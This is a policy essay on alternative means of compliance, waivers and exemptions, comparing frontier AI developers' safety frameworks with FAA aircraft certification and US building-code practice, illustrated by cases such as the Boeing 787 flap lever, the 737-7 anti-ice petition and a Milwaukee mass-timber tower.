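# Alternative means of compliance and exceptions in frontier AI safety frameworks

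## What does it mean to comply by another route?

An alternative means of compliance is a different measure that an authority accepts as meeting the same requirement. Regulators of aircraft, buildings, nuclear plants, workplaces and information security have had to decide when to accept one. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face the same question about their frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which they set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models.

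Suppose an AI developer promises in its framework that once a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, every machine that stores the model's weights will have a device that releases them only when two authorised people approve. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The device is meant to stop any employee from copying them alone. In January a new model reaches that level. One copy is stored in a rented research cluster, and the supplier cannot deliver devices for that cluster before May.

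The security team instead proposes limiting the cluster's outgoing connection to one megabit per second. The weights fill about two terabytes, so a thief would need about 185 days to send the whole file out, and the staff who watch the traffic would have all that time to notice. This may work better than the promised device against a hacker in another country, but it does nothing against a technician who walks out with a disk drive, so the team adds locked cages and a guard who searches bags. Somebody has to decide whether the package is as good as the device, which depends on which thefts one counts and how likely each of them is.

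### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

The developer's difficulty arises because it wrote its promise as a prescriptive rule, one that specifies the measure, in this case fitting the device. A performance-based rule would have specified the result, that no employee acting alone can take the weights, and left the measure open. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, discusses an everyday example from a 1988 American court case, which compared a rule that a car must have lights with a rule that the driver must be able to see in the dark. The court saw little difference between them. The Mercatus Center accepts this for now, but adds that another technology may one day do the job more cheaply, and only the second rule would allow it.

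An inspector can check compliance with a prescriptive rule by looking, and a firm with no safety engineers knows what to buy. Such rules work well where a hazard is well understood and much the same from site to site. But the regulator has to choose the measure in advance, for sites it has never seen and equipment that does not exist yet. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, gives the usual reasons for allowing exceptions in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017): a general rule can fit a particular situation badly, and an emergency can make compliance impossible.

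Exceptions to legal obligations are common. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) reports a computer search of US federal statutes and regulations, which found roughly one word that relieves someone of an obligation for every five or six that impose one. This count probably understates the practice, because statutes and regulations seldom record the individual waivers that agencies grant. The article also distinguishes carveouts, which a rule's drafters write into it for a whole category, from dispensations, which an agency later grants to one applicant.

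Writing only performance-based rules would let a firm choose its own measures without asking, but compliance with such rules can be hard to check. A regulator can measure how far a driver sees at night, but nobody can directly measure the yearly chance that a spy steals a file. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* adds that some of these rules are so narrow that only one measure can meet them, which leaves the firm no real choice. It also cites a study of New Zealand, which suggested that flexible building standards led to a crisis of leaking homes, perhaps tens of thousands of them. Under a performance-based rule, somebody still has to judge whether one measure is as good as another, and often the firm does this in private.

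### Five departures that look alike

The developer with the late devices could proceed in five ways. In all of them the cluster runs without the devices, so they would look much the same to a visitor. They differ in how they affect the level of safety and in whose agreement the developer would normally need.

The developer has an equivalent substitute if it can show that the slow connection, the cages and the bag searches together make theft at least as unlikely as the devices would. The requirement still stands and safety should stay the same, but it may not, because the developer now relies on an argument, which can be wrong, instead of a control that other people already understood. Normally the body that enforces the rule has to agree before anyone relies on the substitute. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this by making a formal finding. ACUS recommends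 that agencies consider such a route for applicants whose conduct "will achieve the same purpose as full compliance".

Suppose that the developer cannot match the devices and asks to run the cluster anyway, because stopping would delay work that it thinks valuable. Permission on those terms is an exemption without equivalence. Whoever grants it accepts less safety for the sake of something else. Only a body with legal power to lift the requirement can do this, and it can underestimate the loss. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships from a water-pollution requirement because, as one of its officials later put it, the agency thought this was "not an important area to deal with". Coglianese and colleagues recount that ships then discharged ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades and brought in the zebra mussels that now clog drainage pipes there. A variance, which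 is a case-by-case permission to depart from a code, can act as either an exemption or an equivalent substitute. It usually carries conditions, which may make up for all or only some of the lost safety.

An interim measure is for a developer that still intends to fit the devices. The slow connection and the guard substitute for them until May. They need not be as secure as the devices, because the added risk depends on how long security is weaker as well as how much weaker it is. Four months of somewhat weaker security may be tolerable where ten years would not be. The enforcing body normally has to agree here too, and it most needs to settle the end date. ACUS advises agencies to announce how long any waiver lasts. Without an enforced end date, the supplier could delay delivery to September and then to the new year, leaving the developer with an exemption that nobody decided to grant.

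Reinterpretation is the hardest of the five to detect. If the cluster keeps the weights in encrypted pieces on many machines, and no piece is useful by itself, a company lawyer might ask whether any one machine really "stores the weights". If the company decides that none does, it doesn't have to install the devices there or provide a substitute. The text stays the same, but people lose the protection they thought it gave them. The reading could be fair and the encryption could be safe enough, but then the company could have argued openly that the encryption was a substitute. Under a public regulation, an agency or a court can reject a convenient reading. Loose wording makes such readings easier. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's first framework, where reasonable observers could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance"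 with a weapon, a phrase that helped define a threshold. If a company interprets a threshold generously enough, its model never crosses it, and the safeguards tied to it are never required.

The developer can instead amend the rule, replacing the two-person device with "controls adequate against a single insider". The cluster then complies, as will every later cluster with similar controls. The change can increase or reduce safety, and it lasts until the next amendment. The rule's author has to agree, and if the author is a US agency, it generally has to publish a proposal and take public comments first. Amending a rule is legitimate, and ACUS thinks an agency that repeatedly approves the same waiver should consider changing the regulation.

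The developer could also switch the cluster off until May, which would be ordinary compliance but would mean losing the use of the cluster until then. Anthropic took a similar step in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

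### What a frontier safety framework contains

A framework ties safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer needs stronger safeguards. Typical thresholds include giving real help to a novice making bombs or other weapons, having serious cyberattack skills, and being able to automate AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the basic unit as an if-then commitment, in which the developer takes steps it announced beforehand if tests show that a model has reached the threshold. The developer uses capability as a proxy for risk. It presumes that a model above the threshold is too dangerous without further safeguards, and does not try to calculate the odds of a catastrophe.

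Most of the safeguards either secure the model's weights or limit what users can get a released model to do. If they are not ready, the developer is supposed to hold the model back. Developers usually test the model's abilities, add safeguards, and then assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Some assess it with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People inside the company then decide whether to go ahead.

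*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include measures against misuse of released models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own revision.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. All of this was voluntary, but some of it now has legal backing. Since January 2026 a California statute has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for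 general-purpose AI take on comparable duties. The US federal government still relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord whose contents Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the plan centres on independent audits and internal controls and leaves the industry to regulate itself.

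### When the author of the rule is also bound by it

Even where a statute now requires a company to follow its framework, the company still writes the framework. An aircraft manufacturer that wants to depart from a rule has to persuade the agency that wrote it, which does not sell the aircraft and can refuse. In the cluster example, the company that wrote the promise and wants to depart from it is also the adjudicator, the body that decides whether to accept the departure. Public regulators are an imperfect standard, because US law puts fewer procedural constraints on agencies when they lift obligations than when they impose them, as Coglianese and colleagues found. An applicant to an agency still needs approval from a separate body, though.

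There is a decent case for letting developers write their own rules at this stage. They know the most about their systems, nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, and a framework written in 2023 was bound to need correction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates voluntary commitments as the weakest design it examined, but it also credits the leading laboratories with investing more in safety infrastructure than any law required.

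The five departures are hard to tell apart when one party controls them all. A developer has little reason to grant itself an exemption, which would require an embarrassing written admission that safety will fall, when it can amend the commitment instead. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers the best measurement so far of how developers use that power. Across twelve revisions of published frameworks, Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% of which weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share excludes 173 commitments that developers added. Developers published explanations for eight of the revisions, but these did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general type of change is enough. Language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the texts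 independently. The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker but much less well on whether the developer had announced the change clearly, so the 75% figure is more reliable than the figures on disclosure.

An outsider who does learn of a departure must still work out what the substitute should be equal to. An aviation engineer can compare a proposed design with one that meets the rule as written. AI developers have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), and many safeguards aim for something like "sufficient" protection, with no agreed test of sufficiency. Outsiders also cannot inspect a company's internal security, which is the subject of the cluster example. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments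 unevenly and did worst on the security of model weights.

Competition also encourages developers to relax their standards. A developer bears the whole cost of its two-person devices, but much of the benefit depends on whether its rivals protect comparable models. If one company relaxes its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow, and under a voluntary framework they can do so without anyone's permission.

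## How does the FAA judge a substitute for a rule?

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, the FAA must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The standards for large airliners make up part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and a citation such as § 25.777 refers to one of them. When an aircraft does not fit the rules, the FAA has four instruments it can use, each with its own legal test.

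### Four instruments

A manufacturer with an unusual method may not need any of them. The FAA's advisory circulars describe acceptable ways to meet a regulation, but they are not binding. *Issue Paper Process* (2014), for instance, describes its procedure as "an acceptable means, but not the only means". A company that prefers its own test method still has to meet the regulation and convince the FAA that it has, but it is not departing from the rule.

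The FAA makes an equivalent level of safety finding when a design does not literally meet a standard. Under 14 CFR 21.21(b)(1), it can still certify the design if the unmet standards are "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety".

An alternative method of compliance (AMOC) usually concerns aircraft already in service. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive ordering owners to inspect the aircraft, repair it or limit its use. Under 14 CFR 39.19, anyone may propose a different fix or deadline "if the proposal provides an acceptable level of safety". "Acceptable" is a looser standard than "equivalent". An airline that asks for three more months to replace a part can hardly show that its aircraft will be just as safe during those months, but it may be able to show that the extra risk is small.

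Under 14 CFR 21.16, if a design has a feature so new that no existing standard covers it adequately, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra rules for that design alone. They may contain only what is necessary for a level of safety equivalent to the one intended in the existing regulations, and the agency may not use them to tighten old standards for ordinary designs. The FAA (2000) wrote special conditions for a version of the Boeing 737-700 whose winglets (upturned wingtips) relied on a system that reduced the loads on them, because Part 25 had no adequate standard for such systems. The conditions took effect two months before the comment period closed. The FAA also used special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, which later overheated in service.

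An exemption releases the petitioner from a regulation altogether. Under part 11, the petitioner has to show that the exemption would benefit the public as a whole, and that it would either not adversely affect safety or provide at least the level of safety in the rule. On paper, this rules out trading safety for convenience, although the first safety test leaves more room for argument than the second. The FAA's *Guidelines for Submitting a Petition for Exemption* warn petitioners not to confuse the public interest with their own finances. The flights that travellers would lose if an airline had to ground its fleet count towards the public interest, but the airline's savings do not. The petitioner's situation must also differ from that of others who have to follow the rule. The FAA's list of common mistakes includes repeating phrases such as "equal level of safety" as if that were enough.

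The FAA cannot exempt anyone from a statute, such as the one requiring pilots in air commerce to hold a certificate. If a petition would set a precedent, the agency normally publishes a summary and allows about 20 days for comments. An exemption typically lasts two years. A petitioner who is refused has 60 days to ask for reconsideration and must point to a significant new fact, an important factual error by the FAA or a mistake in its reading of the law.

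### From request to published memo

The manufacturer starts the process for an equivalent level of safety finding by telling the FAA office in charge of its project which standard the design will not meet and supplying the data for the finding. An FAA project manager then opens an issue paper, a document that records the question and each side's view. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) explains that staff used to handle such questions in conversation and by letter, and that many stayed unresolved without anyone noticing until late in a project.

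An issue paper normally goes through four stages: a statement of the issue and its background, the FAA's position, the applicant's position, and a conclusion. In an equivalence case the applicant's position can come first, because the FAA has no view on a substitute until somebody proposes one. The project office, whose engineers work with the manufacturer from week to week, can only recommend an answer. The decision is made by the "accountable directorate", the part of the FAA that oversees the standards for that class of aircraft. Its staff compare the paper with similar ones from other projects, so two manufacturers with the same problem should get the same answer. A manufacturer that disagrees with the conclusion has to bring new information or a new proposal.

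The directorate must approve the finding in a memo before the FAA issues the certificate. The memo has to identify the regulation, explain why the design needs a finding, and describe the features that don't meet the standard. It then describes the compensating features, which may be design changes, extra equipment or operating limits, and explains how they provide the intended level of safety. It also records what owners must maintain for the finding to remain valid throughout the aircraft's life.

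The FAA puts the memo in a public database and lists its number on the aircraft's type certificate data sheet. The issue paper is harder to get because the agency treats open papers as exempt from disclosure and releases closed ones only after removing sensitive and proprietary information. Outsiders therefore learn the FAA's reasons, but usually after the decision and sometimes without the data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has put proposed findings out for comment before deciding. One, *Equivalent Safety Finding on CS 25.783*, concerned two doors on the Boeing 777-9 that might open in unpressurised flight if a single latch pin failed. Boeing's compensating features included that the doors open fully inward and that only maintenance staff use them.

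### The flap lever of the Boeing 787

The FAA memo *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding on the Wing Flap Control Lever* (2006) shows how the agency reasons. Pilots use this lever to extend an airliner's wing flaps for take-off and landing. It is on the pedestal between their seats, along with the throttles, which control engine thrust. Section 25.777(e) requires the lever to be on top of the pedestal, behind the throttles, in the centre or to the right, and at least ten inches behind the landing gear control. The FAA accepted Boeing's design for the 787-8, which put the lever to the right of the throttles, turning on the same axis, instead of behind them.

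The agency had no guidance on the rule, which had hardly changed since an older code, so the staff first had to work out its purpose. They concluded that the rule standardised the controls so that pilots could work them conveniently and would not confuse them or move one by accident. In the rest of the memo, they treated the purpose more narrowly, as preventing a crew from using the wrong control.

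They then listed the compensating features. The flap lever was completely to the right of all the throttles, which gave more sideways separation than the rule requires, and the FAA accepted this in place of the front-to-back separation. The two controls also needed different movements. A pilot had to lift the flap lever out of a notch before turning it, while the throttles only turned. Boeing added that the crew would notice a mistake quickly, because the 787 showed the flap position on one display and moved the speed markers on another to match. The FAA did not rely on this last argument when it explained why safety was equivalent.

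The fourth feature was experience with seven earlier Boeing models, from the 707 to the 777, that had the same or a similar arrangement. They had flown more than 480 million hours and 260 million flights, and nobody had reported a problem with the relative positions of the levers. The FAA added that pilots who had trained on other Boeing aircraft would already know the layout.

The FAA relied on engineering judgement, supported by a very long record of ordinary crews using nearly the same controls. Nobody calculated how often a pilot would pull the wrong lever under the rule or under the substitute. The record is good evidence, though a pilot who reaches for the wrong lever and corrects the mistake at once may never report it. The argument about training is weaker, because it does not apply to a pilot who comes from another manufacturer's aircraft, and standardisation was part of the purpose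 the staff had identified at the start. A new kind of substitute would have no such record of use. Boeing had one only because its earlier aircraft had flown with the arrangement for decades.

### A rule with a number in it

Equivalence is easier to check when the rule contains a measurable limit. Part 25 once allowed an emergency slide ten seconds to inflate after deployment began, but the FAA cut this to six seconds for most exits. Boeing doubted that the slides on its existing 767 and 777 models could meet the new limit. It obtained findings in 1998 and 2001 that let later versions of both aircraft keep those slides, then asked for the same finding for the 787, which would have similar slides.

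In its *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding for Escape Slide Inflation Times* (2005), the FAA agreed but set a different limit. Each main door and its slide had to be ready for use within ten seconds of someone operating the door, and Boeing had to demonstrate this in repeated tests. The regulations allowed ten seconds to open such a door and six more to inflate the slide, so a design that complied literally could have taken sixteen seconds. The substitute may well have been better than the rule for passengers waiting to get out.

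The FAA tightened a standard, allowed two derivatives of older aircraft to miss it, and then used those decisions as precedents for an entirely new aircraft. Each step was reasonable, but a series of such decisions can mean that a stricter rule has little effect on the manufacturer that prompted them.

The FAA sometimes turns repeated findings into general policy. It treats an issue paper that staff keep reusing as a sign that the subject is ready for written guidance. The FAA's *List of Part 25 Rules with ARAC Recommendations* identifies alternative standards, drafted by an advisory committee, that a manufacturer may cite when it requests a finding. The FAA does not accept every alternative in full. For example, the committee would have let designers ignore flight controls that jam just before landing, but the FAA allows this only if the designer shows that such a jam is extremely improbable.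 Some alternatives have since entered the regulations. According to the FAA's *Transport issues list* (2026), manufacturers that used one set of the committee's criteria for structural stability might once have needed an equivalence finding, but a later amendment removed that need. ACUS recommends a similar approach to waivers that an agency keeps granting.

### Adding equivalence to a rule that lacked it

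A rule's text determines who may offer a substitute, and its drafters can leave people out by accident. After a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the FAA adopted a special regulation, SFAR 88, which took effect in June 2001. It required manufacturers to review the fuel tanks of large airliners already in service and to develop any design changes needed to eliminate every possible ignition source.

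A company applying for a new type certificate could argue that its design was as safe as one that met the same ignition standard, but a company that already held a certificate could not, because § 21.21(b)(1) covers the issue of certificates. The FAA's *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* (2002) corrected this by letting the agency approve a submission that was as safe as full compliance. The agency admitted that it had not foreseen the need for such a provision or the unequal treatment.

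The original rule made manufacturers spend money designing some fixes that the FAA would never have ordered airlines to install, because the ignition sources involved were so improbable. It also ruled out another way of preventing explosions, which is to fill the empty space in the tank with nitrogen. A tank explodes only if it contains both flammable vapour and a source of ignition, and nitrogen makes the vapour much harder to ignite. In 2001 the FAA lacked the data to require this on existing aircraft, but its later research made the idea look more practical. The agency thought such proposals might provide a better long-term solution than ignition prevention alone.

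The FAA made the change without first asking for comments. It argued that a normal comment period would have left manufacturers too little time to use the new provision before their reviews were due on 6 December 2002. The amendment took effect on 30 August, eleven days before it appeared in the Federal Register. The FAA had a fair case for acting quickly, since the amendment only gave existing holders an option that new applicants already had, but outsiders could not object until it was in force.

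### An alternative to an airworthiness directive

Suppose a directive orders airlines to inspect a metal frame for cracks every 1,000 flights, but one airline has already covered the spot with a repair plate. Its mechanics cannot see the frame, so the airline proposes to inspect it with a probe from the other side every 500 flights. The FAA's *Alternative Methods of Compliance (AMOC)* (2026) describes the procedure for such a request.

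The airline sends the proposal through its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees it. The inspector can comment on whether the airline is likely to carry out the inspections reliably, but cannot approve the proposal. The directive names the office that decides. That office assigns an engineer or a pilot to compare the airline's data with the information behind the directive, including any risk analysis, and to decide by "best engineering judgment" whether the proposal is acceptable. If it isn't, the airline gets a chance to correct it. If it is still unacceptable, the office must refuse it and give reasons. The office cannot answer by telephone, and its lawyers don't have to review the answer.

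A written approval must identify the paragraphs of the directive it replaces, the aircraft it covers, the supporting data and any restrictions. If the alternative depends on one airline's maintenance schedule or training, the approval does not pass to the next owner of the aircraft. The office must revoke the approval if the level of safety later proves unacceptable. It normally gives at least seven business days' notice, but in an emergency the revocation can take effect at once, which may ground the aircraft. A "global" AMOC, which any number of operators can use, is harder to revoke because the FAA may not know who is relying on it and so has to replace the directive.

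The FAA sometimes delegates the decision to certain engineers employed by companies and to some companies that hold type certificates, who can approve alternatives without its further agreement. They may do this only if the proposal would return the aircraft to its original certification standards or to other defined and published ones. They can accept small deviations unrelated to the unsafe condition, but if the position of a bracket caused the danger, for example, they cannot let an owner leave it where it is. The FAA can withdraw this authority at any time.

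A manufacturer's own employee may approve a substitute for a government order about that manufacturer's aircraft. This is easier to defend when a published standard defines what is safe enough, because the employee applies a test that someone else wrote. Delegation went further in the certification of the 737 MAX, and it drew heavy criticism after two crashes.

### Requirements closed to substitution

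The FAA's rules for commercial rockets limit substitution more explicitly. In 2020 the FAA replaced many prescriptive launch rules with performance-based ones in a new part 450, and in March 2026 it announced that all launch and reentry licensing would take place under that part (FAA, 2026). An applicant must comply with each requirement unless it "clearly and convincingly" demonstrates that another approach is equally safe (FAA, *Equivalent level of safety*, § 450.37, 2020).

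This wording concerns how sure the FAA must be, not how safe the substitute must be. The FAA's *Updates to Rulemaking and Waiver Procedures* (2018), an earlier rule that opened more of the launch regulations to substitution, defined an equivalent level of safety as an "approximately equal" one, which applicants could establish with or without numbers. The proof, however, had to be clear and convincing. Ground Based Space Matters' *Equivalent Level of Safety but with Higher Burden of Demonstration* (2018), by the lawyer Laura Montgomery, points out that an applicant who follows the rule as written needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that compliance is more likely than not. Requiring stronger proof for a substitute seems sensible, since the FAA has already examined the measure in the rule and knows less about the new one.

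The FAA accepts no substitute for some requirements, however good the proof. Section 450.37 lists them, and all come from § 450.101, which the FAA's *Day 1 Part 450 Workshop Slides* (2020) label "Safety Criteria". They include the ceiling on public risk, which for most people on the ground is one expected casualty per ten thousand launches, and the requirement that an applicant's risk analysis use accurate data and valid methods. A company can propose another way of keeping a rocket's debris away from a town, but it cannot change the ceiling or replace a sound analysis with something else. An AI developer's framework could similarly allow substitutes for a two-person device while setting a level of theft risk that no substitute may exceed.

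For five technical subjects, including flight safety analysis, toxic hazards and protection against lightning, the FAA also has to accept the applicant's method before it will accept the licence application. The agency therefore settles how the applicant will measure the danger before anyone debates the result.

A launch company can still ask for a waiver. The FAA said in 2018 that waivers could take longer than equivalence findings, and that it expected wider use of equivalence to reduce the number of waivers. In July 2026 it proposed waiving requirements of 13 other laws for space licences, because it considered those requirements unnecessary for protecting safety, property or national interests. Applicants would not have to offer anything in exchange.

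### Boeing's petition for the 737-7

Boeing's request to exempt the 737-7, or MAX 7, shows how much can depend on the choice of comparison. In August 2023 the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023) addressed a fault in the MAX family's engine anti-ice system. In certain conditions, using the system in dry air for more than five minutes could overheat the engine inlet. The Air Current's *Boeing withdraws exemption request for 737 Max 7 inlet de-icing system* reported that the FAA let the MAX 8 and MAX 9 keep flying without a redesign if crews remembered to switch the system off in dry air.

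The MAX 7 did not yet have a type certificate, and this fault kept it from meeting part 25. Boeing asked for an exemption until 31 May 2026 while it worked on a redesign. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023) lists the affected standards, which cover materials, structural protection, and the safety of engine installations and other systems. Boeing argued that the MAX 7 would be as safe during that time as the two models already in service, according to The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption* (2024).

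That may have been true, but the MAX 8 and MAX 9 had the same fault. The FAA's guidelines ask a petitioner to show either that the exemption would not harm safety or that it would be as safe as following the rule. Comparing the MAX 7 with two aircraft that share its defect does not show that the exemption would be as safe as following the rule. Boeing could reply that the agency had already accepted the crew procedure for those aircraft, and that it should work as well on the MAX 7. But grounding aircraft in service would have forced airlines to cancel booked flights, while holding back the MAX 7 would only delay an aircraft that no airline was yet using. Every MAX 7 in service would also have added flights on which a crew might forget the switch.

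The FAA never ruled on these arguments. Observers had expected it to grant the petition in January 2024. On 5 January a piece of fuselage blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and the political mood changed. Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024), who chaired an aviation subcommittee, wrote to the FAA to oppose the petition. She warned that an overheated inlet could break apart and send debris through the cabin wall, endangering passengers in window seats behind the wing. Boeing withdrew the petition a few days later. Deccan Herald's *Boeing withdraws bid for safety exemption for Boeing 737 MAX 7* quotes a statement in which Boeing defended the request as consistent with FAA procedure but promised "an engineering solution" before certification.

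The blowout had nothing to do with the anti-ice system, and the technical case was the same in late January as in December. But public and congressional trust in Boeing had fallen, and the petition depended on that trust because crews would have had to compensate for a fault that Boeing had not yet fixed. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, about two months after the requested relief would have expired. It first required a redesigned anti-ice system and changes to the flight-control software and cockpit alerts, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026).

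## When may a building depart from the code?

The FAA both writes the rules for aircraft design and judges substitutes for them, but American building regulation divides that work. The International Code Council (ICC), a private association, publishes the International Building Code (IBC) as a model. It has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, and many amend it when they do, as Koch, Hunter and Amini describe in *Review of the Code Development Efforts for Tall Mass Timber Buildings*. The building official of the city or county where the building will stand normally judges any substitute.

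The code contains some substitutions. ICC's *2027 International Building Code*, for instance, lets some four-storey apartment buildings have a single exit if they have specified safeguards. An applicant who wants a substitution the drafters did not foresee has to persuade the official to approve it.

### Equal in six respects

The International Building Code's clause on alternative materials, design and methods was section 104.11 through the 2021 edition. The 2024 edition expanded it and moved it to section 104.2.3, as Banks explains in *2024 International Building Code Updates*. The new text, which Thomas reproduces in *2024 IBC Update*, requires an alternative to comply with the intent of the code and to be "not less than the equivalent" of what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, durability, and fire and other safety, where each applies.

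Older editions listed fire resistance where the new one lists fire safety. Fire resistance is how long a wall or column can contain a standard fire or carry its load during one. Fire safety also includes how easily a material ignites and how much smoke it gives off, so a panel that holds back flames for an hour could still fail the new requirement.

The alternative has to match the code in every respect that applies, so an applicant cannot make up for a shorter life with extra strength. The AI developer that wanted locked cages and bag searches instead of a two-person device would have to show that these measures last as long as the device. It is doubtful that they would if they depend on a guard staying alert for years.

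The official must approve an alternative that passes the test, and must give written reasons for refusing one. Before deciding, the official may demand tests, a report from a qualified engineer or laboratory, and a peer review by an outsider the official has approved. Tests must be large enough to predict how the finished construction will perform, because a small sample of a wall panel can burn differently from a whole wall. If no recognised test exists, the official approves the testing procedure. The city must keep the application and the decision on file.

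ICC's *BCAC PC Report* (2022) proposed a further limit in the new clause, which would have barred this route for anything the code specifically prohibits, on the grounds that ICC members had already voted against it. A correction in ICC's *2024 International Building Code Errata* (2024) appears to have deleted that limit from the first printing. Washington State Building Code Council's *Alternative Materials, Design, and Methods of Construction and Equipment* (2024) quotes the matching clause of the fire code without it. Under that wording, an applicant can still argue that a prohibited design is as good as a permitted one.

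### Modifications and appeals

Suppose an owner is converting an old warehouse into flats, and the only place for a staircase is between two columns that are four inches too close together for the width the code requires. The owner has no better staircase to propose and wants to build a narrower one. The official can grant this as a modification under section 104.2.4 if a special reason makes it impractical to follow the strict letter of the code in that building. The modification must still respect the code's intent, and it must not lessen health, accessibility, life and fire safety or structural requirements.

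That last condition makes sense only if the official considers the safety of the building as a whole. Read literally, it would rule out any narrower staircase, since the width of a staircase is itself a safety requirement. The official might instead ask for sprinklers or limit how many people may use the upper floor. This gives the official a good deal of discretion, but the official cannot avoid the condition by reinterpreting the code, because section 104.2 forbids interpretations that have the effect of waiving a specific requirement.

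An applicant who disagrees with the official can go to a board of appeals. The model code allows three grounds for appeal: that the official misread the true intent of the code, that its provisions do not fully apply, or that the applicant is proposing an equally good or better form of construction. The board can overrule an official who wrongly judged a wall to be inferior, but it has no authority to waive requirements. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Limitations on authority* repeats that restriction almost word for word.

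Local amendments can alter this. One ordinance on eCode360, a website that publishes municipal codes, refers to the board "varying the application" of the code, which suggests a wider power. The ordinance requires at least three votes in favour and bars members from cases where they have a personal interest.

### Hardship is a reason in zoning law

Zoning law controls how owners may use their land, including how close to the boundary they may build. A zoning variance usually rests on hardship. For example, if the required distances from the boundary leave no room for a house on a narrow triangular lot, the owner can ask to build closer. Details vary by state, but the owner generally has to show that the problem comes from the land and that relief would not harm the public interest. The owner does not have to prove that the neighbours will get as much light as before. Under the building code,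 an owner's hardship may justify a different method, but a column must still be as strong as the code requires.

The IBC does use a hardship test for flood zones. An official may relax the required elevation of a building there only if the site is unusual, the lot could not otherwise be developed, and the change is the smallest that would give relief. The change must not raise flood levels or add to threats to public safety. The official must also warn the applicant in writing that building lower increases the risks to life and property and will make flood insurance more expensive.

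The word "variance" alone doesn't show which test applies. Wisconsin uses it for departures from its building code, but petitioners must propose an equivalent degree of safety, and cost is not a significant factor, according to *Petition for Variance* from Wisconsin DSPS, the state department that reviews the petitions. If fire safety is involved, the fire department must submit a statement. DSPS considers each petition separately, so an earlier approval does not entitle the next applicant to a variance.

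### Reports that many cities can use

A company that sells a new metal connector for wooden beams would not want to prove again in every city that the product is adequate. The drafters of the 2024 clause explained that the old one assumed separate evidence for each project, but officials had come to rely on evaluation reports that cover a product wherever builders use it. The ICC Evaluation Service, which issues many of these reports, belongs to the ICC's own group of organisations, so the group that writes the model code also evaluates alternatives to it.

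The manufacturer applies for the report and pays for it. Laboratories test the properties that matter for the intended use, such as a connector's strength under load and resistance to corrosion. The Evaluation Service compares the results with its published criteria and issues a report that states the permitted uses and conditions. Few local building departments have the laboratories or specialists to do this themselves.

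The official still has to approve the use of the report, because the evaluators know the product but have not seen the building. A connector they tested for dry interiors may appear in the plans for a seaside deck. Evaluators also have a commercial reason to keep manufacturers happy, since manufacturers pay them. Misleading certificates helped combustible cladding gain acceptance at Grenfell Tower in London.

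The 2022 proposal would have required accredited evaluators and criteria developed with public input. The text that Thomas reproduces instead lets officials decide which evaluators to recognise, and requires the report only to identify its criteria. The code therefore gives officials who know little about evaluators less help than the drafters intended.

### A 25-storey timber tower

Ascent, an apartment building in Milwaukee, is 284 feet tall and has 19 storeys of mass timber (large structural members made by gluing smaller pieces of wood together) on a six-storey concrete base. The city's code limited timber buildings to 85 feet, largely because of the danger a fire would pose to firefighters.

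Accounts of the legal route differ. Fernandez, Komp and Peronto, who work for the building's engineering firm, Thornton Tomasetti, write in *Mass timber hybrid high-rise in Milwaukee sets precedents* (2024) that the approach rested partly on section 104.11. But a city official told ENR in *Milwaukee's 25-Story Ascent Stacks Up as Tall-Timber Role Model* that this section was not available, because Wisconsin does not adopt chapter 1 of the IBC. The official is probably right about the formal basis, since the developer's team filed four petitions for variances. A Wisconsin variance also requires equivalence, so the team needed much the same evidence either way.

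The city compared the tower with the tall noncombustible buildings that the code allows. The columns needed a three-hour fire rating, and the beams and floors needed a two-hour rating. The designers wanted to leave about half the timber visible, so they could not cover all of it with plasterboard.

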